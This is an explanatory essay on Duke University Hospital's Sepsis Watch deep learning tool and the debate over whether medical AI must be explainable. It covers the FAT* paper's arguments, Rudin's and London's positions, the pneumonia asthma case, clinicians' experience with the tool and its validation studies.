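# "The Human Body Is a Black Box": Sepsis Watch and the debate over explainable AI in medicine

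## The paper's case against relying on explainable models

Sepsis Watch is a hospital system for detecting sepsis, a harmful response to infection that can cause organ failure and death, and for tracking its treatment. It combines a deep learning model, a tablet application, and nurses who watch the application and call doctors about the patients it flags. Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, launched it in November 2018. In January 2020, nine people who had built or studied the system presented *The human body is a black box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper argued that a hospital can trust such a tool, and hold its makers to account, without being able to explain how the model reaches its scores.

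The nine authors were arguing against official opinion. The US government's research plan for artificial intelligence had recently declared that "Truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI", and that both the user and the designer need a comprehensive understanding of the system. Miliard's *Trump administration updates AI strategy, with emphasis on transparency, data integrity* reported that the White House wanted explainable systems and no black boxes in health care in particular. The authors were also defending a choice their own team had already made, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely.

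### Sepsis, SEP-1 and the black box

Sepsis is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. At Duke, about one in five admitted patients develops it, and about one in ten of those dies during the stay. Yet doctors have no single standard way to diagnose it. Competing definitions cover different patients, and when sepsis experts from across the country reviewed the same cases, they often disagreed about who had it.

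Treatment is much more uniform. Since 2015 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the large public insurance programmes, has required hospitals to report how often they comply with SEP-1, a treatment bundle that requires dozens of timed steps in the six hours after detection. In late 2025 the patient group Sepsis Alliance still described SEP-1 as the only nationally standardised measure of whether patients get timely sepsis care, while CMS was taking comments on new measures to supplement it. So a doctor may be unsure whether a patient has sepsis, but knows what to do once it is diagnosed. Sendak and colleagues give this as a reason for not prioritising explainability, because the rules prescribe the same treatment whatever the cause.

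A deep learning model passes data through many layers of simple calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the outputs match known answers. People call the finished model a black box because it can have millions of weights, far too many for a person to trace how it turns a patient's data into a score.

There are two ways around the problem, and the Duke team used neither. The first is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, such as a short list of rules or a points score. The second is a post-hoc explanation, which leaves the black box as it is and uses a separate method to approximate how it reached its output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes one popular method, SHAP, which estimates how much each input moved a particular prediction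 away from the average.

### Four arguments

Sendak and colleagues begin by doubting the assumption of explainable AI enthusiasts that clinicians have the technical and quantitative skill to question a model, debug it and even improve it. They also doubt that clinicians want to do this work, since it would take attention away from patients.

This argument is convincing against explanations written for engineers, but weaker against plainer ones. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Anna Goldenberg, who was helping to build a model to predict cardiac arrest at a Toronto children's hospital, said that doctors are suspicious when they cannot see which clinical factors a system considers. They do not need to know how deep learning works. They want to know how the system's decisions would compare with their own, and they find out by testing it on cases.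 This testing partly supports Duke's position, because anyone can test a black box the same way.

The next argument is that a risk score should not have to meet a higher standard than a laboratory test. A doctor who orders a blood test has little idea of how the laboratory produced the result, but acts on it knowing the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, made the same comparison to Undark using magnetic resonance imaging, which clinicians use every day without really understanding it.

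Sendak and colleagues write that doctors can use laboratory tests without understanding how they work because regulators make sure that the tests are reliable. But they call the regulatory frameworks for machine learning in health care "nascent", and conclude that hospitals must put in substantial effort of their own to build trust. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, told Undark that AI does not look like a blood test or a scan, and that the authorities had not yet worked out how to make sure that it is acceptably safe. The analogy with laboratory tests could therefore hold for a medical model one day, but it does not show that doctors could rely on a model launched in 2018 in the same way.

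Another difference is stability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, quotes a critic's example of a model for detecting eye disease in diabetics. The model beat expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand left it with many images it could not grade. *Lost in digitalization* (Stier, 2026) makes a related argument against comparing AI to drugs that work for unknown reasons. A drug's mechanism stays the same even if nobody knows it, but an adaptive AI system's algorithm keeps changing after approval. Even a "locked" system, whose algorithm no longer changes, may receive new kinds of data.

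Blackman and Veerapen object to treating a model's poor performance in new settings as a case for explanations. They argue that the problem comes from faults in the model's design or training data, which open reporting of its development can reveal, and that an explainable model can perform just as poorly.

 Sendak and colleagues also accept that changes in data can alter a model's behaviour, and their remedy is close monitoring.

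The paper's title quotes an unnamed member of the Sepsis Watch team. Doctors can often apply medical knowledge without knowing what causes an illness, and the biology of sepsis remains poorly understood. "The Human Body Is a Black Box" therefore asks what an explainable algorithm for sepsis would even be.

The paper's argument conflates not knowing how the body works with not knowing how a model works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that explaining a model is different from explaining the world. Even if nobody knows why an infection turns into sepsis in one patient and not in another, a high score could come from a real drop in blood pressure or from a mistyped temperature, and a nurse who could see which would know how seriously to take the alert. The argument about treatment is stronger. If every septic patient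 gets the same bundle, the reasons behind a score will not change the treatment steps, though they could still change the decision to start.

Finally, there is no agreement on what "explainable" or "interpretable" means. This point has held up well, as Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, still find no consensus on what an adequate explanation is, in medicine or in AI generally. Hatherley and colleagues argue that the black box problem is really several problems. Understanding a whole model, understanding a single output, detecting discrimination, and resolving conflicts between a doctor's judgment and a model's output are different tasks, and no single technique will do them all.

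But people can work without an agreed definition. Sepsis has no agreed definition either, so the Duke team settled on one with its clinicians and trained a model to predict it. Rudin similarly argues that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is impossible, so each field should work out its own.

Sendak and colleagues still want to keep the values that drive people towards explainable AI, such as transparency and accountability, but they want to re-examine how "those values might be achieved by other means". They offer their own working practices at Duke as an example. They write that model outputs "do not need to be explainable", but that clinical decisions do need explanations and justifications, and that getting from an output to a decision takes considerable labour.

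"The Human Body Is a Black Box" claims that interpretability does not by itself make a technology fair or accountable, which few people would dispute. It also makes the stronger claim that a hospital can do without interpretability. Its four arguments support the first claim much better than the second.

### Rudin's objection

All four arguments assume that a black box is in use and concern whether it needs an explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who also works at Duke, asks why anyone should use a black box in the first place. Sendak and colleagues cite her among the experts who see explainable machine learning as the way to protect patients. This obscures her position, because she thinks explaining black boxes is a mistake.

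She argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. So every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

Rudin's alternative is to build interpretable models from the start. She calls it a myth that these models must be less accurate. She writes that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the features have a natural meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant gains. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes banning black boxes where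 an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods are.

Rudin's claim may apply to Sepsis Watch, because vital signs and laboratory results are features with a natural meaning. But these data arrive at irregular intervals and the model has to update its score every hour, so its input is not a tidy table, and Rudin says "often" rather than "always". Sendak and colleagues justify deep learning partly by its "potential performance benefits". Settling the dispute would require measuring how far the network outperforms the best interpretable model that someone could build from the same records.

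### The asthma rule

The best-known medical example on Rudin's side is about pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate but readable system, trained on one of the same datasets, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

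Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Anyone who used the rule to decide on admission would have sent home patients who needed that care. The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma. They still chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of risk factors, because they could not tell what else the neural networks had learned. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

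Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model of this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, the probability of death, and g is a fixed function that converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of features. A doctor can view each single-feature term as a graph and each pair term as a heat map. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs.

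The researchers trained the model on the records of 9,847 of 14,199 patients and tested it on the rest. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable model scored 0.857. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, scored 0.846. The published comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model was probably about level with them.

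The asthma pattern turned up again, this time in a graph that anyone could see. An expert could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these patterns, because the asthmatics among the test patients had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low risk would have scored well.

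This is strong evidence that seeing inside a model can protect patients even when nobody has a full theory of the disease. But it depends on someone knowing enough to find the pattern odd. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. They are certain of fewer such facts about sepsis and might mistake a strange pattern for a discovery, so the Duke team's point about poorly understood diseases still has some force.

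### London's defence of accuracy

The philosopher Alex London, whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as the figurehead of those who rank accuracy above explanation, argued in 2019 that medicine's knowledge of causes is still in its infancy and that opaque decisions are common in it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London argues that careful testing is what protects patients, and that any preference for a less accurate model puts their health at risk. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises the idea by saying that patients care more that something works than that their physician knows precisely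 why.

London also answers the asthma case, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote. London argues that the model correctly predicted the chance of death under standard medical practice, and that the mistake was expecting it to show who would be in danger without care. With fuller data on treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthmatics do badly outside intensive care. London's remedy is to define the model's task and validate the model for that task alone.

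That logic is right, but someone still has to notice that the data don't fit the question, and in the 1990s people noticed because they could read the rule. A trial against usual care, which London also recommends, might have exposed the problem too, though possibly by harming patients in the trial.

Critics have raised another objection to the lithium comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works but knows which factors went into the decision to prescribe it, and can see, for instance, that a patient is unlike the people in the trials. A doctor using a black box does not know which factors went into its output. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the doctor can compare the patient with the population in the training data, much as with a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity but would not have helped with asthma, since the training data contained plenty of asthmatics.

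Stier objects that a system's success in a population does not show that it will work for a particular patient, who has never been treated on its advice. The same limit applies to every drug and to interpretable models. Stier answers that the gap matters little when someone understands the mechanism and a great deal when nobody does, but he offers this as a warning and says his claims do not rest on empirical evidence.

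London and Rudin disagree less than it seems. London's argument is persuasive where accuracy and interpretability conflict, and *Data over dialogue* notes that it assumes they do. Rudin claims that the two often don't conflict when the data is structured. Blackman and Veerapen try to settle the matter with mathematics: interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but the two may be equally accurate, and hospitals choose among the models that people have built, which may not include the best possible one. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis that sides with London, calls the trade-off "at the very least a live debate" and thinks it is most likely to be real for tasks such as classifying images. Sepsis Watch uses health records, where Rudin's case is stronger.

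Philosophers still disagree about explainability, and Blackman and Veerapen found neither a consensus nor a trend over time in the works they reviewed. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations against Rudin, arguing that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that people still rely on those reasons. They would combine such explanations with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call "institutional explanations", which describe who designed a system, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with its users. The Duke team offers similar information, but without post-hoc explanations.

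Sendak and colleagues define trust as a person's belief that the system is appropriate and accurate. Good relations between designers and nurses can produce that belief whether or not it is true. Mattioli and Pelillo would not accept the belief alone. They hold that trust has to be justified, that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe a system is trustworthy, and that opacity undermines that justification.

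## How Sepsis Watch was built and what observers saw in use

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke had tried an automatic alert based on a general score of how ill a patient is. It fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and did not improve outcomes. Sendak and colleagues reported that staff cancelled 86% of its notifications, while Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) reported 63% in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*.

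In October 2015 a group of front-line clinicians proposed another attempt. They believed most failures in sepsis care came after detection. Patients often received some items of the treatment bundle and then missed the follow-up steps due at three and six hours. Most of the software the team built therefore tracks treatment, and the deep learning model is only one component.

### One patient's path through the system

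Suppose a woman arrives at the emergency department with a cough and a fever. Every five minutes, Sepsis Watch pulls new data from her electronic health record and checks them against the hospital's fixed criteria for sepsis. In the version Futoma and colleagues used, the criteria were at least two persistently abnormal vital signs, a blood culture drawn for suspected infection, and a laboratory result pointing to early organ failure. If she meets the criteria, a black card for her appears on a nurse's tablet.

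The deep learning model runs separately, once an hour, and scores each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Patients who score above 60% appear as red cards. Only about one in five patients above this cut-off turned out to have sepsis, so the score is not a literal probability.

Sepsis Watch runs on a tablet used by a rapid response team (RRT) nurse, a critical care nurse who works across the hospital and monitors the emergency department remotely. After an alert, the nurse reads the notes and results in the patient's full chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient's care. The nurse may not diagnose or treat. The physician, who doesn't see the application, decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching or start treatment.

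If the physician decides to treat, timers start for the three-hour and six-hour steps of the bundle, according to Duke Health's *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*. The nurse follows up on any missing items, and Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* adds that this continues as the patient moves from the emergency department to a ward.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that in testing before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the fixed criteria and about 7 were at high risk. Roughly two thirds of the flagged patients therefore came from a rule that a person could read, so clinicians who trusted Sepsis Watch were trusting that rule as well as a black box.

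### From measurements to a score

The model needs a value for every measurement at every hour, but staff take measurements at irregular times and order some tests rarely. Futoma and colleagues filled the gaps with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats each reading as a noisy sample from an underlying curve and estimates the whole curve from the samples. In its simplest form the method assumes that

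cov(f_m(t), f_n(s)) = K_mn · e^(−|t − s| / l)

Here f_m(t) is the true value of measurement m at time t, and f_n(s) is the true value of measurement n at time s. The covariance on the left measures how closely the two values vary together. K_mn is the part that depends on which measurements they are, such as blood pressure and lactate. The exponential shrinks towards zero as the two times move apart, and l sets how quickly. A lactate result from two hours ago therefore counts for more than one from yesterday, and a new blood pressure reading can shift the estimate for lactate.

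Duke's version sums three such terms, so that measurements can change at different speeds, and lets past drug doses shift the curves. It estimates each of 34 vital signs and laboratory values, with uncertainty, at every hour since admission.

These estimates go into a recurrent neural network, a deep learning model that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of earlier steps. For each hour, the network combines that summary with the 34 estimates, 35 facts known at admission (such as age and earlier illnesses), and counts of the drugs given from eight classes, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the Gaussian process and the network together on most of a set of 51,697 Duke admissions, about a fifth of which involved sepsis. The computer repeatedly drew possible curves from the Gaussian process and adjusted the weights to reduce the average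 error across the draws.

The network also receives a marker showing which laboratory tests staff had taken since the last hour. Doctors order many tests only when they suspect a problem, so including this marker can improve the predictions. But a high score may then partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion, and the nurse who sees the red card can't tell how much.

Futoma and colleagues illustrated their model with the case of a 37-year-old woman who deteriorated in intensive care after heart surgery. Using her past records, the model detected sepsis 17 hours before she received antibiotics and 36 hours before she met the definition. The version of Sepsis Watch that Duke launched would not be suitable for her, because the team did not train its model for intensive care and warned against using it there.

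The first version Duke used also left out the Gaussian process, so the hospital was running a simpler model than the one in the team's technical papers. In their implementation study, Sendak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and engineering effort, and say the loss in performance was minimal. This gives some support to Rudin's view that complexity often adds little accuracy on structured records, although the remaining network was still a black box.

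### What stood in for explanation

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the FAT* paper, studied the team before the launch. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish 2018) reports that the researchers distinguished between proving that a model works and proving how it works. Because their model was uninterpretable, they felt they had to test it "even more rigorous[ly]". The technical lead said that no amount of relationship-building would have won trust if the model had not outperformed every comparable model on data it had not seen.

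Elish also recorded the remark about the human body that became the paper's title. She contrasts sepsis with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood and the right treatment depends on the cause. By the team's reasoning, the case for an unexplained model is therefore weaker for cardiogenic shock. Yet Duke Health lists early identification of cardiac shock among the next projects to use the lessons of Sepsis Watch.

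The team's substitutes for explanation started with the choice of problem, which Duke's clinicians made. The clinicians also helped select the data and agreed on the definition of sepsis. They expected a model trained on Duke's own patients to outperform one from elsewhere.

For three months before the launch, the system ran silently on live data. To check the threshold for a red card, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. They were told to contact the patient's doctors if they saw someone who needed immediate help. Staffing also shaped the threshold, because the team wanted no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, which it considered a suitable load for one nurse.

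The team registered a clinical trial in advance, with set outcomes and targets, and discussed turning the system off if care did not improve. The trial compares care before and after the launch. The researchers had considered randomising patients, but only a small group of nurses had the training, and they might have applied what they learned from Sepsis Watch to patients in the comparison group.

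An external safety board oversaw the trial. Its members included the chief nursing officer, so it was apparently external to the project rather than to Duke. A governance committee of nurses, doctors and managers met monthly, received weekly figures on alerts and bundle compliance, and approved changes. The developers remained responsible for the software under the motto "we built it, we own it". A 55-inch monitor in their office showed the model's current scores.

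These measures make it easier to hold the designers responsible for how the system performs overall, which is what Sendak and colleagues mean by accountability. They are much less help to a nurse looking at one red card at night. Monthly figures can show a committee that the model has deteriorated, but not whether a particular patient's score came from a typing error.

### The Model Facts sheet

The Model Facts sheet, a one-page summary based on drug labels, is the measure closest to an explanation. It lists the model's purpose, the data it uses, its performance, its proper and improper uses, and warnings. One warning is that the model "is not interpretable" and gives no rationale for high risk scores. According to other warnings, clinicians should not treat the output as a diagnosis, and should stop using the model if its performance deteriorates or staff raise concerns.

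The idea came from work on a different Duke model, which predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) recall in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that someone in a planning discussion asked whether doctors could also use the model to decide who should go to intensive care. The question reminded the team of the asthma rule.

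The Duke team wrote down what the model was for, which is close to London's remedy, whereas Rudin would make the model itself readable. A label like the Duke team's can prevent misuse that its writers foresee, but it would not have revealed the asthma pattern to people who had not already found it.

The label in the FAT* paper reported performance as AUROC. Two months later, the label's designers wrote that AUROC gives a clinician who receives an alert "no actionable guidance", and they published a version that also included positive predictive value. They warned that the label still needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Researchers had already tested the similar "Drug Facts" boxes in several randomised trials.

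Duke kept using the sheets for its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, a 2023 account of the institute's methods. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) gives some support to the idea behind them. Clinicians interviewed for it wanted information about a tool to be available whenever they used it, preferably inside the software, and in familiar terms such as false positives. A sheet separate from the software meets only part of that request.

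The team was less open in its choice of words. One physician told Elish that "machine learning" had a negative connotation among doctors and that "predictive analytics" was the preferred term. The Duke team called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used "artificial intelligence" in any communication or presentation. This may have kept hype out of the hospital, but it was an odd choice for a team that hoped to achieve transparency by other means.

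### The cost and the four recommendations

All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. That excludes the time of the graduate students, medical students and clinical fellows who took part. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and doctors who would have to work together. A hospital without Duke's in-house staff could face higher costs.

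Sendak and colleagues draw four recommendations from the experience:

- Define the problem rigorously and in context, starting from what clinicians at the hospital need.
- Build relationships with everyone the tool affects, from nurses to the information technology department.
- Respect professional discretion, so that the tool supports clinicians' decisions and does not replace them.
- Create lasting feedback loops between designers and users.

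This is sensible advice, but a team could follow all of it with an interpretable model, so the recommendations don't show that explanations are unnecessary. At most they show that a hospital needs to do a lot besides choosing a model, and the Duke team makes a good case for that.

### What nurses and doctors reported

Two qualitative studies examined the tool in use. For the FAT* paper, the anthropologist conducted 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and observed for more than 30 hours. Her funding came from outside Duke. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with eight RRT nurses and seven emergency physicians, conducted between January and April 2019 and lasting about 35 minutes each. Department leaders invited the participants, who were volunteers.

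Both studies cover a single hospital, and people who built the tool helped write up the results. Four of them, including Sendak, are named inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to the company Cohere Med. They hold no equity in the company, according to the disclosure in *A Path for Translation of Machine Learning* (2020). Sandhu and colleagues did not interview any patients.

The nurses praised the tool's accuracy and preferred it to the earlier alert. The physicians trusted it less. They reported false alarms, such as in patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease, and one had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Several also thought emergency physicians at a large teaching hospital were already good at spotting sepsis, and the tool would be more useful to trainees or smaller hospitals.

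The missing explanations may not account for the physicians' doubts, because the nurses and physicians also differed in other ways. Three of the eight nurses had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses had also received figures on the programme's success, while the physicians experienced it mainly as phone calls that interrupted their work. Neither study included a version with explanations, so it is unknown whether explanations would have narrowed the gap.

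Some physicians asked the nurses why the model had flagged a patient, especially when the patient did not look septic. One nurse told the interviewers, "Obviously, I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way". The nurse was talking about red cards and also black cards, which come from fixed criteria, so even the readable part of the system did not always give its users a reason.

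Another physician found that ordering blood cultures seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, every time, and concluded that the algorithm gave the cultures too much weight. That may be right, but a blood culture is also one of the fixed criteria, so the calls may have had nothing to do with the neural network. A stated reason for the calls would have settled the question and shown that they reflected the physician's own suspicion.

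These doctors wanted a reason they could compare with the patient in front of them, not an explanation for debugging a neural network, which the FAT* paper doubts clinicians want. Such a reason matters most for an early warning, because the model is most useful when it flags someone who still looks well, and that is when the doctor has the least evidence to check it against. Sandhu and colleagues warn that limited explainability and false alarms threaten trust, particularly for patients without visible symptoms. Five of the FAT* paper's nine authors also co-wrote the Sandhu paper.

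Several physicians wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught, which is evidence that a black box can provide. The nurses said their own trust had grown as they watched the predictions come true. The anthropologist's observations suggest that experience can also correct excessive trust, since clinicians may have believed the model too readily at first but adjusted over time.

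### The nurses' work

Nurses started reading the patient's chart before calling the physician, to prepare for questions. The designers had not planned for this. The nurses put together a clinical case for taking the model's colour rating seriously. On a typical call, a nurse would mention the patient's complaint and the tests already ordered, and then ask whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis.

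The nurses still looked for reasons that would make sense of the score, though these may not have been the factors that produced it. This is the best evidence for the FAT* paper's claim that decisions need justification even where model outputs do not. Some nurses were uncomfortable calling with little information and waited for more to appear in the record, which used up part of the time that an early warning is supposed to gain.

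*Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report by Elish and Watkins for the research institute Data & Society, calls this kind of effort repair work. In their account, a new technology breaks existing social arrangements, and someone has to repair them before the technology can function. At Duke, the RRT nurses did most of this work, which hospitals often overlook and undervalue.

One disruption was to the hospital hierarchy, since nurses now had to phone senior doctors they often didn't know about patients the nurses hadn't seen. One nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Some doctors initially feared malpractice suits if they received a call and decided against treatment. The nurses learned to be brief and polite, to avoid calling just before a shift change, and to discuss several patients in one call. Grouping calls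 spared the doctors some interruptions, but it could delay news of a patient whose score had just risen.

After the interviews, the team also changed the workflow so that nurses no longer had to call when a physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

Elish told Hao that without an explainable algorithm "you need to build trust in other ways". At Duke, much of that trust rested on the nurses. According to Royer's *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a summary of the Data & Society report, Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in physicians' minds, rather than because of the alerts themselves. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about feeling that the Sepsis Watch people were upstairs, looking down. That feeling could make a doctor more vigilant even if the model's scores were poor, and a comparison of care before and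 after the launch cannot separate this effect from that of the alerts.

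## What validation and patient outcome studies show

The Duke team relied on evidence of the model's accuracy rather than an explanation, so its position depends on how strong that evidence is. The Model Facts sheet reports two AUROC figures, which measure how well the model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who do not. The model scored 0.882 on Duke admissions from 2014 and 2015 that the team had held back from training, and 0.943 on emergency department visits from March to August 2018.

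The rise in AUROC doesn't mean that the model improved, because the two groups of patients differed. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), the main accuracy study of the Duke model, reports that 19.0% of the earlier patients developed sepsis, against 6.4% of the later ones. The earlier group contained only people ill enough to be admitted, while the later group included everyone who came to the emergency department. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, so adding such patients raises the AUROC without making the model better at hard cases.

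### Deep learning against simpler methods

Bedoya and colleagues came closest to the comparison that could settle the dispute with Rudin. They compared the deep learning model with three simpler machine learning methods and three scores that hospitals already use. They also used a more practical measure than AUROC, which was how many of the 17.9 sepsis cases a day each method would catch before the patient met the sepsis criteria if the hospital tolerated an average of three alarms an hour.

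| Method | AUROC | Cases caught early per day |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's deep learning model | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| Random forest | 0.836 | 10.1 |
| Cox regression | 0.849 | 9.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 8.0 |
| SIRS score | 0.756 | 5.8 |
| NEWS score | 0.619 | 3.0 |
| qSOFA score | 0.481 | 2.2 |

The last three simply count abnormal signs. qSOFA, which experts had recommended by consensus in 2016, did slightly worse than guessing. Cox regression and logistic regression both add up weighted risk factors, so a person can see how much each factor contributes.

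The deep learning model easily beat the hospital scores. It led Cox regression by about one patient a day and logistic regression by about two and a half. One patient a day matters for a disease this deadly, and the lead is evidence against the idea that complexity adds nothing on structured records. But both regressions are basic methods, and the study did not test anything like the readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which outperformed logistic regression. An interpretable sepsis model could therefore trail the deep learning model by less than one patient a day.

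Bedoya and colleagues credit the model's lead over simple methods mainly to the Gaussian process, but the team left it out of the launched version and reported minimal loss. The Gaussian process can't explain much of the lead if removing it made so little difference. If Bedoya and colleagues are right, however, the launched model had a smaller advantage over simple methods than the published figures suggest.

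### The test in Ohio

A model can do well at the hospital where it was trained and badly elsewhere. Bedoya and colleagues expected that each new location would probably have to retrain their model. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the version trained on Duke's records from 2014 and 2015. The test covered 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. A 2024 preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for each department. The last two columns below use an alert cut-off score of 0.6, the same as for Duke's red cards. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

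| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts per day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 29 | 19.5% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 12 | 18.6% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 3 | 12.8% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 3 | 17.9% |

This is a good result for a model that was several years old and tested in another state. The model also performed well for both racial groups the researchers compared, with an AUROC at Akron City of 0.918 for white patients and 0.911 for Black patients.

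The figures also show why a clinician should not rely on AUROC. Green has the highest AUROC but the least reliable alerts, because sepsis is so rare there that even a low false alarm rate among patients without sepsis produces more false alerts than correct ones.

Most of the people who ran the test at the new hospitals were already connected to the system. Eleven of the fifteen authors worked at Duke, three at Cohere Med and one at Summa. Five of the Duke authors had written software licensed to Cohere Med, according to the preprint's disclosures. The test was retrospective, so it changed no patient's care, and it included no rival system.

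### What one red card is worth

Duke's own figures allow a rough calculation of what a nurse faces. In the FAT* paper, Sendak and colleagues put the positive predictive value at 20% for scores above the cut-off. Their implementation study counted about 7 high-risk patients a day. Together these give

7 × 0.20 = 1.4

Each day, one or two red cards are correct, and the nurse makes five or six calls about patients who do not develop sepsis.

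The two figures come from different papers, however, and may not count the same thing. The 20% could refer to hourly scores or blocks of time rather than patients. The count of seven also looks low compared with the Ohio results. Akron City would have had 29 alerts a day at the same cut-off, even though its emergency department is less busy than Duke's and sees less sepsis. The text of the Ohio preprint gives 7 alerts a day for Akron City at almost the same predictive value, which conflicts with the preprint's own table. The table is more plausible, because Akron City had about six septic patients a day and seven alerts with one in five correct could not have caught most of them.

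The share of correct alerts is more certain than the number of alerts, because other sepsis models are also right about one time in five. That rate is not necessarily bad for a serious disease if a false alert only leads to a phone call. But it is an average across all red cards, so nurses at Duke read the charts to choose between the seven on the screen.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

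A larger sample cannot fix one weakness in the accuracy figures for sepsis models, which is that the models may draw on doctors' own suspicions. The inputs to Duke's model, for example, include things doctors do because they suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics and measuring lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The nurse gives the antibiotics, and at three the model's score jumps. At four the laboratory reports a high lactate, so the patient now meets the criteria for sepsis. An accuracy study would count this as a correct prediction an hour in advance, although the doctor had suspected sepsis an hour before the score jumped. The physician at Duke who complained that ordering blood cultures set off calls may have been describing the same problem.

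Duke's definition counts a patient as septic only if someone has ordered a blood culture, which can make the model look worse than it is. If a doctor misses a case of sepsis and never orders the culture, a red card for that patient is recorded as a false alarm, even though the hospital wanted the model to catch such cases.

Sendak and colleagues disclosed that the model used clinicians' actions as inputs, and had found that this improved its performance. Other researchers recommend the practice for models meant for real hospitals. A lactate order is evidence that a patient may be ill, but the doctor already has that evidence, so including it can raise the AUROC without making the alert more useful.

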